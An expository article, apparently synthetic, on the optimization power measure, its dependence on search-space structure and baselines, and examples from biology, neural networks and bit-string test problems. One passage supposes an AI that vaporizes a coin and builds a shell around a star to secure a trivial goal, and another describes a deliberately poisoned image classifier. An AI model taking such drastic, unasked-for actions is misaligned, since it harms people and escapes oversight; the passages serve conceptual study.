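# Measuring optimization power and the structure of the search space

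## What optimization power measures, and the objection from the shape of the space

Optimization power is a proposed measure of how strongly a process steers towards outcomes that rank high in some preference order. The process can be a person planning a route, natural selection acting on a population, or a chess program. In its best-known form, the measure takes the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached and converts it to bits, with each halving of the share adding one bit. A process that lands in the best millionth of the possibilities scores about 20 bits.

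Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, proposed the idea in two blog posts in 2008. *Optimization* sketched it in September, and *Measuring Optimization Power* stated it more fully six weeks later. Almost immediately, readers objected in the comments on both posts that the count leaves out how the outcomes are arranged. Two spaces can have the same number of outcomes and the same small number of good ones, yet one may be easy to search and the other nearly impossible.

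### The basic terms

The *search space* is the set of outcomes, or candidate solutions, at which a process could end, such as all the positions a chess game might reach or all the ways to put together the parts of a car. An *optimizer* is any process that tends to end at outcomes high in some preference ordering. *Searcher* is the more exact word for an optimizer that evaluates one candidate after another. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better but doesn't measure how much better one is than another, so it doesn't show whether the best outcome beats the second best by a little or a lot.

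The *baseline distribution* gives the probability of each outcome when no optimizer is at work. The simplest baseline makes all outcomes equally likely, so probabilities can be found by counting outcomes. The choice of baseline can change the score a great deal.

Two more terms describe how outcomes are arranged. The *neighbourhood* of an outcome is the set of outcomes a searcher can reach from it in one move. For a king on a chessboard, that is up to eight squares. For someone correcting a text one letter at a time, it is every text that differs from the current one by a single letter. A *local optimum* is an outcome with no better neighbour, though better outcomes may exist further away. A searcher that accepts only improvements stops there. Optimization power depends on the search space, the preference ordering and the baseline, but not on neighbourhoods or local optima. The objection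 starts from that omission.

### The definition, worked on eight outcomes

To score a result *x*, count every outcome that ranks equal to *x* or higher, divide by the number of outcomes in the space, and take the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal. With a baseline distribution *P* in place of the plain count, the formula is

OP(*x*) = −log₂ *P*(an outcome ranks at least as high as *x*)

The probability inside the logarithm is the *tail fraction*. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of several such proposals, describes it as the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. This description also applies to infinite spaces, where counting outcomes is impossible.

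Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and no ties.

| Outcome reached | Outcomes at least as good | Tail fraction | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | about 1.4 bits |
| Fourth best | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |

Moving up from second place to first adds a whole bit because it halves the target, while moving up from last place to seventh adds only about a fifth of a bit. The runner-up gets 2 bits whether it is nearly as good as the winner or hardly better than third place, because the ordering doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. Ties lower scores, so if six of the eight outcomes share the bottom rank, all six score zero.

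Yudkowsky says he uses a logarithm because of the scale of the numbers involved. He remarks that one would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. His example in *Optimization* is a car made of something like 10²⁹ atoms, where only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible arrangements would drive. Fractions that small are awkward to handle, but their logarithms are ordinary numbers, and each additional bit means the target is half as large.

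The logarithm also makes the scores for independent problems add. The chance of doing this well on both of two such problems by luck is the product of the separate chances, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* worked this out for a toy puzzle with eight states. A machine that leaves the puzzle in its best state scores 3 bits. If it does so twice, the tail fraction is 1/64 and the score is 6 bits.

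The scores add if and only if "at least as good" means at least as good on each problem separately. For example, second place on two of the eight-outcome problems scores 2 + 2 = 4 bits, because four of the 64 combinations are at least as good on each. If a gain on one problem can instead make up for a loss on the other, so that only the sum of the two ranks matters, then a first place with a third place counts as equally good. Six combinations now qualify, and the score falls to about 3.4 bits.

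The commenter with the puzzle found additivity a little odd for another reason. A mechanical solver seems to grow more powerful each time somebody hands it the puzzle again. The suggested remedy was to call the score of an observed result the "pressure" exerted, and to reserve "power" for the optimizer's expected score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* likewise averages over the possible results of an action, so an action that leads to the best or the second-best of eight outcomes with equal probability has a power of 2.5 bits.

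### What the number was for

Yudkowsky wanted the score to serve first as evidence that an optimizer is present. The tail fraction is the probability of a result this good without an optimizer, so a high score should surprise anyone who believes there is none. Low scores are weak evidence, since even a blind draw from eight equally likely outcomes earns about 1.1 bits on average. Earning 20 bits by luck would take around a million attempts.

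The measure works only if we fix the preference ordering independently of the result. Otherwise, after any thirty coin flips, someone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence of heads and tails, and credit the mind with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's safeguard comes from the theory of data compression. A hypothesis about what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of later observations by at least its own length. The hypothesis that a coin wants to land heads fails this test even if the coin always does, because "it always lands heads" is shorter than any story about what the coin wants.

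Another commenter objected that the tail fraction has the same fault that critics find in p-values. Whether a result is evidence of an optimizer depends on how probable that exact result is with an optimizer, compared with how probable it is without one. If every optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though luck alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right about the probability theory, so a number of bits supports the presence of an optimizer only when combined with some expectation of how strong optimizers are.

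The other purpose was to have a standard that did not presuppose an account of intelligence. In *Optimization* Yudkowsky proposes to measure intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. On that view natural selection can be powerful and still stupid, because it produced the butterfly, which no engineer can build, but needed a whole planet's ecosystem and an enormous amount of time. The later post also requires intelligence to work across many domains. A commenter there distinguished optimization power from intelligence with the example of a village idiot who learns the password to a huge forgotten bank account. The idiot now has far more optimization power than Einstein but is no cleverer than before.

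Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to compute exact scores for most real problems. He compared the measure to exact Bayesian updating, an ideal that practical methods try to approximate.

### The hill and the mountain range

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power*, whom others call David, raised the issue of how the search space is arranged. He asked people to picture preference as height above a plain. One optimizer climbs the only hill in its space, while another finds the highest peak in a space with many hills. The two spaces are the same size, and a random draw is equally likely to hit the top of either, yet the first optimizer seems less powerful.

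David gave no figures, so this example supplies some. Two grids of 1,024 by 1,024 cells each contain the whole numbers from 1 to 1,048,576 as heights, with each number used once per grid. On the hill grid, the largest number is near the middle and the heights fall ring by ring towards the edges. The range grid is divided into 1,024 tiles of 32 by 32 cells, each with its own hill, and the 1,024 largest numbers are on the 1,024 peaks. Each grid is a *landscape*, meaning a search space together with a neighbourhood and a value for each outcome.

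The hill climber follows a simple rule. It moves to the highest of the cells around it, of which there are at most eight, and stops when none is higher than its own. On the hill grid, this takes it from any starting cell to the summit in at most 512 moves. Only one cell in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) is that good, so the hill climber scores 20 bits. The range climber, by whatever method, finds the highest of the 1,024 peaks on the range grid. It also scores 20 bits, because that grid too has only one cell in 1,048,576 that good.

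On the range grid, the hill climber walks up to a nearby peak and stays there, because every peak is a local optimum. From a random starting cell, it reaches the highest peak about once in 1,024 tries. Otherwise it ends on a lesser peak and scores between 10 and 19 bits, typically about 11. So the measure distinguishes the two optimizers when they work on the same difficult landscape, but not when each works on its own landscape. Looking more closely at the heights wouldn't help, because the two grids have the same *value distribution*, meaning the same number of outcomes at each value. They differ only in where those outcomes lie.

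The range climber may have succeeded because it searched for a long time. A searcher that checked all 1,048,576 cells would also find the highest peak, and few people would call it strong for doing so. Part of the intuition David appealed to is about how much searching a result took.

David made two claims in the thread. The first was that power should be defined relative to all the properties of a space, in addition to the preference ordering and the random baseline. Tim Tyler, another commenter, took this to be about size and replied that search spaces are often unbounded. David answered that he meant structure, not size. Going up still works on a bigger hill, he argued, but the structure of the space limits what a given optimizer achieves. He suggested scoring both climbers by their average over a whole class of topographies. His second claim was that measures of power for optimizers on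 different spaces "do not compare meaningfully."

One can hold either claim without the other. Someone could keep the 2008 definition but decline to compare 20 bits on one space with 20 bits on another, or could add facts about structure to the definition in the hope that the new scores would be comparable across spaces.

David thought, correctly, that he might be echoing Shane Legg, who had worked on formal definitions of machine intelligence. In a comment under *Optimization*, Legg had pointed out that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically out of reach if the structure is absent or misleading. He also argued that if the number quantifies the power of a mind, as Yudkowsky had proposed in the post, a very high score ought to indicate a powerful mind, yet a very simple algorithm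 on modest hardware can achieve one.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky classed David's point as "trying to measure how much effort something takes". His own measure adds up outcomes and was not meant to describe the structure of a space relative to a particular way of searching it.

The underlying argument is that which points count as neighbours depends partly on the searcher. One kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds immediately, and the neighbours that a human designer sees are not the ones that natural selection reaches by altering DNA. The range grid is rugged for a searcher that steps to adjacent cells. For a searcher that always moves to the next higher number, wherever it lies on the grid, the same range is a single slope with no false summits. If the argument is right, "all the properties of the space" will not settle how hard the range is to climb, and anyone who wants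 to discount easy successes has to specify which searcher they were easy for.

Yudkowsky's remark about checkers makes the same point. Shortly before, researchers had produced a program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard opening position. If a problem takes no optimization power once somebody can solve it as mechanically as water runs downhill, then playing checkers now takes none. Yudkowsky meant this as an absurd conclusion to which David's argument seemed to lead. The program plays as well as it did before anyone proved it correct, and random moves are just as unlikely to match it. Some readers took the remark at face value, but a later comment, evidently Yudkowsky's own, corrected this by calling the solver the maximally powerful optimizer for that game, if not the most efficient one.

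Yudkowsky gave Legg a longer version of the argument, using the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. After one large effort, its programmers could win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Winning had become easy for them, but Deep Blue still had to steer every game to a win, so Yudkowsky argued that one should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, not with the programmers. The same applies to gradient descent on a smooth problem, which looks unimpressive to people who know the method but would have looked harder to Archimedes. On this view, how impressive humans find something is a real quantity, but a complicated one that depends partly on facts about humans, and it is better to construct it from the simpler measure than to start with it.

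This is a good answer to the first of David's claims as he worded it, because ruggedness is not a property of a set of outcomes alone. But that doesn't make ruggedness a matter of taste, as an exchange between Legg and another commenter shows. Legg agreed that any hard space becomes easy if someone lists its points in order of desirability and picks the first, but whoever made that list has already solved the problem. The long slope on the range grid is of this kind, since a searcher could follow it only by knowing in advance where each next higher number was. Once the searcher's possible moves and initial knowledge are fixed, the number of false summits in its way is as objective as the number of cells.

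The checkers example is weaker against the second claim. David had said that the hill climber's 20 bits and the range climber's 20 bits stand for different abilities, not that the hill climber exerts no power. Yudkowsky hardly disputes this, since he leaves effort and impressiveness to a different measure. The two scores are equal because the two results would be equally improbable without an optimizer. Much of the disagreement is over the word "power", which suggests an ability of the optimizer, while the formula describes a result.

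In his answer to Legg, Yudkowsky partly treated optimization as a capacity. He described an optimizer as something that brings events to the same small set of outcomes from many different starting points. The hill climber does this from every cell of the hill grid, but from roughly one cell in a thousand on the range grid. With a requirement like this, the arrangement of the outcomes matters again for any searcher that moves step by step.

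That leaves several questions open. Can one describe an arrangement exactly, and in a way fair to searchers with different moves? How should a score penalize a searcher for the candidates it evaluated along the way? If one tests an optimizer on many spaces, who chooses them? David and Yudkowsky also both took the two spaces as given, which leaves the more basic question of how much of the 20 bits is due to the optimizer and how much to whoever drew up the list of possible outcomes.

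## How the list of possible outcomes sets the number

Whoever draws up the list of possible outcomes has a large say in the score. Suppose the list has *N* equally likely outcomes and *k* of them are at least as good as the one reached. The tail fraction is then *k*/*N*, and the score splits into two terms:

OP = log₂ *N* − log₂ *k*

The first term depends only on the length of the list, and it grows whenever someone adds outcomes worse than the one reached. The second term depends on how close the optimizer got to the top of the ordering.

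### Longer lists

Suppose an agent has to print a whole number, zero or above, and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, only one of the 10¹⁰ possible printouts is as good as 0, and the agent scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, the agent still prints 0 but scores about 66 bits. Each extra digit adds about 3.3 bits because it increases the number of worse printouts the agent could have produced.

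In Tim Tyler's version of the example, the task is to find the smallest prime above a million, which is 1,000,003. This answer scores about 30 bits if the candidates are the whole numbers from a million to a billion, and about 40 if they run up to a trillion, although the same short calculation finds it in both cases. Leaving numbers that aren't prime off the list lowers the score by between four and five bits.

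In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Tyler gave the example of compressing the human genome by finding the shortest program that prints it. He doubted that it matters whether one searches programs smaller than one gigabyte or smaller than ten, but the choice greatly affects the score. The larger space has about 2 to the power of 72 billion times as many programs, so the same program, found in the same way, scores 72 billion bits higher.

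The arithmetic is correct. A printer that produces random twenty-digit numbers is less likely to print 0 than one that produces random ten-digit numbers, so the longer list makes the result more surprising. But the extra 33 bits come from the longer list, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a fact about the agent.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave an extreme example of padding the list of outcomes. The ordering puts "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top and any number of ways of breaking them below it. With 1,023 such ways and a uniform count, an agent that does nothing scores 10 bits. The commenter concluded that a score has to take account of what would have happened anyway. If the baseline distribution makes unbroken physics practically certain, the score is practically zero however many violations are listed. Weighting outcomes by probability therefore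 stops this kind of padding from inflating the score, but it requires someone to supply the probabilities.

### Lists without an end

Many search spaces have no natural limit, and a uniform count fails for them. If an agent prefers small numbers, its score for printing 0 grows without bound as the list of printable numbers gets longer. So does its score for printing a million, because the million and one numbers at least that small become a vanishing share of the list. If the agent prefers large numbers, its score for printing a million approaches zero, because nearly every number on a long enough list is better. The same is true of any other fixed number, so the measure can't reflect the agent's preference for two million over one million.

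No probability distribution can give every whole number the same probability, because the total would be infinite if that probability were positive and zero if it were zero, when it must be 1. The baseline therefore has to favour some numbers over others, and the choice can matter enormously. Both baselines below give 0 a probability of one half and make larger numbers steadily less likely.

| Baseline probability of the number *n* | Agent that prefers small numbers prints 0 | Agent that prefers large numbers prints 1,000,000 |
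|---|---|---|
| 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | 1 bit | 1,000,000 bits |
| 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) | 1 bit | about 20 bits |

Nothing about either agent or its preferences favours one row over the other. A commenter on the 2008 post proposed a universal prior, which gives more weight to outcomes that a short program can produce.

### The same outcomes on another scale

A bounded space can also lack an obvious way to count outcomes uniformly. Suppose an engineer wants to maximize the probability that a machine part survives each year, and achieves 0.99. If all yearly survival probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely at baseline, the tail fraction is 0.01 and the engineer scores 6.6 bits.

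Someone else might describe the same parts by their chance of lasting ten years, which is the tenth power of the yearly rate. The engineer's part has a ten-year rate of about 0.904. If all ten-year rates are equally likely, the tail fraction is 0.096 and the score is 3.4 bits. The part and the ordering are the same, since a part with a better yearly rate also has a better ten-year rate, but "equally likely" now refers to ten-year rates instead of yearly rates.

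A change of scale can't reverse the order of two single results. Every outcome at least as good as the better result is also at least as good as the worse one, so the better result never has the larger tail fraction. But the gap between their scores can change. A part at 0.99 scores twice as many bits as a part at 0.9 on the yearly scale, and more than five times as many on the ten-year scale.

Once scores are averaged over several results, even which of two engineers has more optimization power can depend on the choice of units. Suppose one engineer always produces a part with a yearly survival rate of 0.992, while another reaches 0.9999 half the time and otherwise produces a part that always fails within the year. On the yearly scale, the first engineer scores higher, with 7.0 bits against an average of 6.6. On the ten-year scale, the second scores higher, with an average of 5.0 bits against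 3.7.

A part that never fails would score infinitely many bits on either scale, because a single point on a continuous scale has probability zero. Adding gambles to a short list of outcomes can also make a score infinite. The best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 3 bits. If every gamble among the eight, such as an even chance of the best and the worst, also counts as an outcome, and the baseline is spread evenly over all of them, then the certainty of the best outcome is one point in a continuum. An optimizer that delivers it now scores infinitely many bits, even though it does nothing differently. Ranking the gambles requires numbers for how much better one outcome is than another, but any such numbers give the same result.

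### Variables that the ordering ignores

Some additions to the list do not change the score. Suppose each of the eight outcomes can occur with the wall of the room painted in any of 1,000 colours, and colour does not affect the ordering. Of the 8,000 outcomes now on the list, 2,000 are at least as good as the second-best result. That is still a quarter, so the result scores 2 bits as before.

Splitting outcomes into versions leaves a plain count's score unchanged only if every outcome splits into the same number of versions. If the best of eight outcomes came in 1,000 colours and the other seven in one each, the best would make up 1,000 of 1,007 outcomes and score about a hundredth of a bit instead of three bits. A baseline distribution avoids this problem if the versions of an outcome share its original probability. The 1,000 coloured versions would then have a total probability of one-eighth,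 the same as the best outcome had before the split.

Yudkowsky used this property to reconcile optimization with the second law of thermodynamics. His example in *Measuring Optimization Power* is a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows which way it is set, and someone forces it to the good setting. Under the second law, the disorder removed from the switch must go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The universe's total disorder hasn't fallen, but the outcome has improved by one bit relative to an ordering that ignores the photon. Yudkowsky added that the second law would rule out optimization entirely if preferences did not separate what people care about from everything else in this way.

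Effort spent on anything the ordering ignores does not raise the score. A commenter under the same post imagined an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell around a star to power endless checks that the coin is gone. Its score is still just under one bit, because tails would have come up about half the time anyway. The maximum score depends on how much of the baseline the top rank of the ordering covers, which here is about half.

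### Where a baseline could come from

*Order-theoretic optimization* explains that without a baseline, an ordering of outcomes is still enough to tell whether a system is moving up that ordering. Comparing how strongly two systems are optimizing typically requires something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function (which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is).

A uniform count is the natural choice when a physical process makes the outcomes equally likely, as thorough shuffling does for the orders of a pack of cards. In other cases, such as the engineers', the probabilities it gives still depend on how we choose to describe the outcomes.

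Another candidate is the distribution of outcomes in a world without the optimizer. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. An observer thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. With the robot it ends up tidy, so the robot scores 11 bits. If the observer becomes surer that nobody else would have tidied up and lowers the chance to 1 in a million, the robot's score rises to about 20 bits, although the observer has learned nothing new about the robot.

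The same commenter suggested replacing the imagined world with a controlled experiment. An experimenter would set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot in it, then set it up the same way and record what happens without the robot. This is practical for a robot, but it requires a situation that someone can set up twice, which rules out natural selection on Earth and most other processes that happen once.

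Even the experiment depends on how the observer compares worlds that contain the robot with worlds that don't. A complete description of the world after the robot has finished includes the robot, so no baseline world matches it. A tidy room without a robot therefore counts towards the tail fraction only if the observer ranks it at least as high as a tidy room with one. If the observer ranked every world with a robot above every world without one, the tail fraction would be zero, and the robot would score infinitely many bits even for leaving the room untidy. The natural way to get 11 bits is to treat a tidy room as the same outcome whether or not it contains a robot. Grouping detailed states into broader ones like this is called coarse-graining.

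The grouping is uncontroversial for the robot. It is harder when the optimizer changes a large part of the world, because it's then unclear which changes belong to the outcome and which are just traces of the optimizer's presence. The observer must also match some possible worlds with impossible ones. The baseline includes worlds in which the room stays untidy, and the observer must pair each of them with a world that is the same "apart from the robot", although the robot would never have left the room untidy.

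*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* partly solves this by comparing the agent with a reference agent in the same environment, such as one that always takes a "null action" and lets events unfold. Both worlds then contain an agent, which makes the pairing easier. But inaction isn't always neutral. If the null action for the driver of a moving car is to let go of the wheel, most baseline outcomes are crashes, and the driver scores several bits just by staying on the road.

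The 2008 post also suggests a third source, the beliefs of an observer who supposes that no optimizer is present. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, tested this on an older example of Yudkowsky's, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any single turn but is confident that they will arrive. To score the friend, we rank outcomes by how quickly they reach the airport and use a driver who turns at random as the baseline. Suppose there are ten intersections with three ways to go at each, and one route is the fastest. A random driver would take that route once in 59,049 trips on average, so a friend who takes it scores about 16 bits.

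Demski's difficulty is that the visitor doesn't believe the friend is turning at random. The visitor thinks the friend is trying to reach the airport, so under a baseline built from the visitor's actual beliefs, the turns would look random but the car would still arrive in good time. A visitor who was 95 per cent sure that the friend would take the fastest route would credit the friend with less than a tenth of a bit. To get the 16 bits, the visitor must forget that the friend is trying to reach the airport while keeping every other belief about the city and the car. People can often do this, but Demski suspects that any exact procedure for it would need to detect the agent first to know what to forget. If so, the measure can help to check a claim that something is an agent, but not to find agents.

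A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* took the same worry much further. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and the baseline can reflect this by giving tacos a lower probability in deserts. But the commenter argued that working out how likely each outcome is by default is "the entire problem", because it amounts to working out which tasks are hard, which is close to what the measure was meant to show.

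Others in the thread replied that the score is a direct application of Bayes' rule and was always relative to a prior (a set of beliefs held in advance). A result surprises only someone who expected something else. One of them added that an attempt to measure optimization without a counterfactual prior is equivalent to choosing one, "while pretending it is 'objective'".

The reply explains why a score needs a baseline but not how to choose one, which is most of the work in computing the taco's score. There can still be something to measure once the baseline is settled, though, so the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. In some cases, people know exactly what process generates the outcomes but have still had to measure the tail fraction.

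### Measured tail fractions

Biologists were using the same formula before 2008. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, define the functional information of a system as

I(*E*ₓ) = −log₂ F(*E*ₓ)

Here *x* is a function that the system can perform, *E*ₓ is how well it performs it, and F(*E*ₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform it at least that well. One example is RNA, a chain molecule built from four kinds of unit. The function is to bind GTP, a small molecule found in cells, and the degree of function is the binding energy. If we rank RNA sequences by how strongly they bind and count them all equally, the functional information of a sequence is its optimization power. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* credits the idea to the biologist Jack Szostak and his coworkers, and extends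 it to things that aren't alive. Patterns of sand dunes, for instance, can be ranked by how strong a disturbance it takes to destroy them.

In 2001 Szostak and Anthony Keefe in effect measured a tail fraction by blind sampling. They made proteins by stringing together 80 amino acids at random and kept those that stuck to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. *The Legend of ATP* reports that they found four families of these proteins among 6 × 10¹² random sequences. That is one in 1.5 trillion, or about 40 bits. *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* rounds the rate to one in 10¹².

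The raw count probably understates how common such proteins are, because selection can lose some of the molecules it is meant to catch. If it lost nine binders out of ten, the true score would be about 37 bits. One advantage of a logarithmic measure is that a tenfold error in the count changes the score by only 3.3 bits.

There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible proteins of this length, and *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* calls even a library of 10¹³ random sequences an extremely sparse sample of them. A sparse sample can still be used to estimate a fraction, just as an opinion poll needn't reach most voters, but its size limits how small a fraction the experiment can detect. A sample of 10¹³ will usually contain nothing much rarer than one in 10¹³, so the experiment can't measure scores far above 43 bits, while the best protein on the full list could score up to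 346 bits.

The fraction also depends on how good an outcome must be to count. *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* describes an experiment in which the biologist George Smith exposed an antibody to 22 million viruses, each carrying a short random protein fragment on its coat. He recovered 16 different fragments that bound to it, a rate of about one in a million, or 20 bits. The strength of the wash determined how tightly a fragment had to bind to be counted, so a gentler wash would have left weaker binders in place and raised the rate.

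For some molecules, researchers can calculate the fraction instead. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* gives estimates for several ribozymes, which are RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. A particular sequence of *L* units has a probability of 1 in 4ᴸ, or 100 bits for 50 units. But many sequences do the same job, because only some positions need a particular unit, and others need only match a partner elsewhere in the chain. Counting these requirements gives about one working sequence in 10¹² or 10¹³ for ribozymes such as the hammerhead, or 40 to 43 bits.

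The calculation includes a further factor, sometimes in the thousands, for the number of ways to insert random units where they do no harm. A thousandfold factor lowers the score by 10 bits. Longer chains leave more room for such insertions, so here a larger space can make the target easier to hit by chance, the opposite of what happened with the printer. The score depends on how many of the added outcomes are good as well as on the size of the space.

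The largest number comes from neural networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights drawn from a distribution that the programmers chose, so we know exactly what distribution the weights would have without the optimizer. They estimate that the probability of such a draw already behaving almost exactly like the trained model is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight.

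Scherlis and Belrose estimate how much probability the region around a trained model contains. Nobody could measure this by sampling networks until a good one appeared, so they start from the trained weights and move in a random direction until the model's predictions have changed by more than a small set amount. They repeat this in many directions and combine the distances into an estimate. In a space with millions of dimensions, a few unusually long directions account for most of the volume, and random directions almost always miss them. The simplest version of the method is therefore very likely to underestimate the probability by millions of orders of magnitude. To improve it, they used information the training algorithm had already collected to favour directions in which the model's behaviour changes slowly.

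Their work also encountered the problem of unbounded spaces in practice. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, some pixels were never used in the test images, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the results. The region around the trained network therefore has infinite ordinary volume, which treats all weights alike. Its probability under the starting distribution is finite, and weights that make no difference to the results don't affect that probability, just as the colour of the wall didn't matter earlier.

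The 1.2 billion bits differ from an optimization power because the estimate covers only networks in the region around this one that behave like it. A tail fraction would include every network that is at least as good, wherever it lies and however it behaves, which would raise the probability and lower the score. The method also tends to underestimate the size of the region, which again makes the score too high. Scherlis and Belrose say it's unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

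In another experiment, they trained an image classifier normally and then trained a "poisoned" copy, which was rewarded for doing badly on a separate set of images while still doing well on its training data. The poisoned network was worse at classifying new images. By the end of training it also occupied a smaller region than the normal network, so its behaviour was less likely to arise by chance. Ranking the two networks by accuracy on new images would give the poisoned one less optimization power, but it has more bits on this measure.

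## Problems with the same score and very different difficulty

Once the list of outcomes and the baseline are fixed, every result has a definite score, but the score doesn't measure how hard the result was to find. We can see this by keeping the same outcomes and values but changing which outcome has which value.

### Shuffling the values

If each outcome in a finite search space has a card showing its value, then under a uniform baseline, an outcome's tail fraction is the fraction of cards showing at least that value. Shuffling the cards and dealing one to each outcome doesn't change the values in the pack, so a result with a value of 15 gets the same score before and after the shuffle.

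Let *f*(*x*) be the value of outcome *x*, and let π(*x*) be the outcome that receives the card from *x*. The new values *g* then satisfy *g*(π(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). If *k* outcomes are at least as good as *x* under *f*, the *k* outcomes that receive their cards are exactly those at least as good as π(*x*) under *g*. With *N* outcomes, *x* under *f* and π(*x*) under *g* therefore both score log₂(*N*/*k*).

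The proof does not use neighbourhoods, and the score depends only on the distribution of values, which some researchers call the density of states. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) describes a proposal by H. Rosé and colleagues to judge difficulty from this distribution, treating a problem as harder if the number of solutions falls off faster towards the best value.

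Optimization power is an exact measure of difficulty for blind search, in which the searcher learns nothing from its earlier draws. Benjamin Doerr's *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) gives the exact distribution of the waiting time when a searcher draws at random and may draw the same candidate twice. If a share *p* of the candidates is good enough, the searcher needs 1/*p* draws on average. When *p* is the tail fraction, 1/*p* is 2 to the power of the score. Searchers that learn from their earlier draws can do much better or much worse.

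### Four problems on strings of 20 bits

Simple test problems from the theory of randomized search show how large the differences in difficulty can be. In the four below, the candidates are all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) 20-character strings of zeros and ones, and the baseline makes them equally likely. Each problem has exactly one best string, so finding it always scores 20 bits.

The searcher is a hill climber known as randomized local search. It starts from a random string, then repeatedly flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the new string if it is at least as good as the old one. Its search effort is the number of strings it evaluates, including the first.

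In *OneMax*, the value of a string is the number of ones in it. When *k* zeros remain, *k* of the 20 possible flips are improvements, so the climber waits 20/*k* flips on average for the next one. A random string has about ten zeros, which gives a total of

20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 58.6 flips

*Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (Doerr and Doerr, 2013) shows that the randomness of the starting string lowers this by about half a flip. Adding the first evaluation brings the total to about 59 evaluations.

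In *LeadingOnes*, the value is the number of ones before the first zero. A string that begins 1110 has a value of 3 whatever follows. Only flipping the first zero raises the value, which takes the climber 20 flips on average. The bits further right don't affect the value until the climber reaches them, so each has an even chance of already being a one by then. On average, the climber has to fix ten bits at 20 flips each, for a total of 200 flips.

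In *Needle*, one string has a value of 1 and all the others have a value of 0. The searcher doesn't know which string is the needle, and an evaluation that returns 0 rules out only the string evaluated, so the best strategy is to try strings in random order without repeats. Carola Doerr's *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the average number of evaluations this takes as (N + 1)/2 for N strings, or about 524,000 here. The hill climber takes about 1.1 million flips on average, because every neighbour ties with the current string, so it wanders and often returns to strings it has already tried. That is slightly more than drawing strings at random with repeats would take.

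*Trap* is OneMax with one change: the string of 20 zeros, which was the worst, becomes the best. Improvements still lead towards the string of 20 ones, which is as far as possible from the best string. The climber finds the best string only if it starts there, or if it starts at a string with a single one and flips that bit first. The chance of either is 1 in 524,288. In every other run, the climber gets stuck at the string of 20 ones because all the neighbouring strings are worse.

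| Problem | Value of a string | Hill climber's average cost | Hill climber's usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Number of ones | About 59 evaluations | 20 bits |
| LeadingOnes | Number of ones before the first zero | About 200 | 20 bits |
| Needle | 1 for the needle, 0 for the rest | About 1.1 million (524,000 for blind search without repeats) | 20 bits |
| Trap | Number of ones, but 21 for the string of 20 zeros | About 59 to get stuck | 19 bits |

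The score of 19 bits on Trap is correct, because only two strings are at least as good as the one where the climber ends. But the climber got there by moving away from the best string. If it restarted from a new random string each time it got stuck, it would need about 31 million evaluations to find the best one, about 60 times as many as blind search without repeats.

Whether a score of 19 bits amounts to failure depends on how much higher the best string's value is than the runner-up's, which the ordering doesn't record. The climber scores 19 bits on two versions of Trap that differ in this gap. In the version in *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020), the best string is one unit ahead of the runner-up. In the version in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013), the best string of 20 bits has a value of 40, and no other string has a value above 0.

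The range is even wider for a simple evolutionary algorithm that flips each of the 20 bits with a probability of 1/20 and keeps the new string if it is no worse. It can cross a gap of any width in one step, but it takes a very long time to cross wide ones. On OneMax it needs at most about 155 evaluations on average. On Trap it usually reaches the string of 20 ones and then has to flip all 20 bits at once, which happens about once in 10²⁶ attempts.

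*Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* describes OneMax as the easiest problem for this algorithm and Trap as the hardest, among all problems on bit strings with a single best string. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) proves the claim about OneMax, showing that any problem the algorithm solves faster must have more than one best string. A score of 20 bits can therefore mean that the algorithm solved the easiest problem of this kind or the hardest.

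### What a shuffle does to OneMax

These four problems give the same score only for the best string, because their value distributions differ below it. For example, the second-best strings on OneMax score 15.6 bits, while the second-best string on Trap scores 19 bits. A shuffled OneMax has the same scores as the original at every level.

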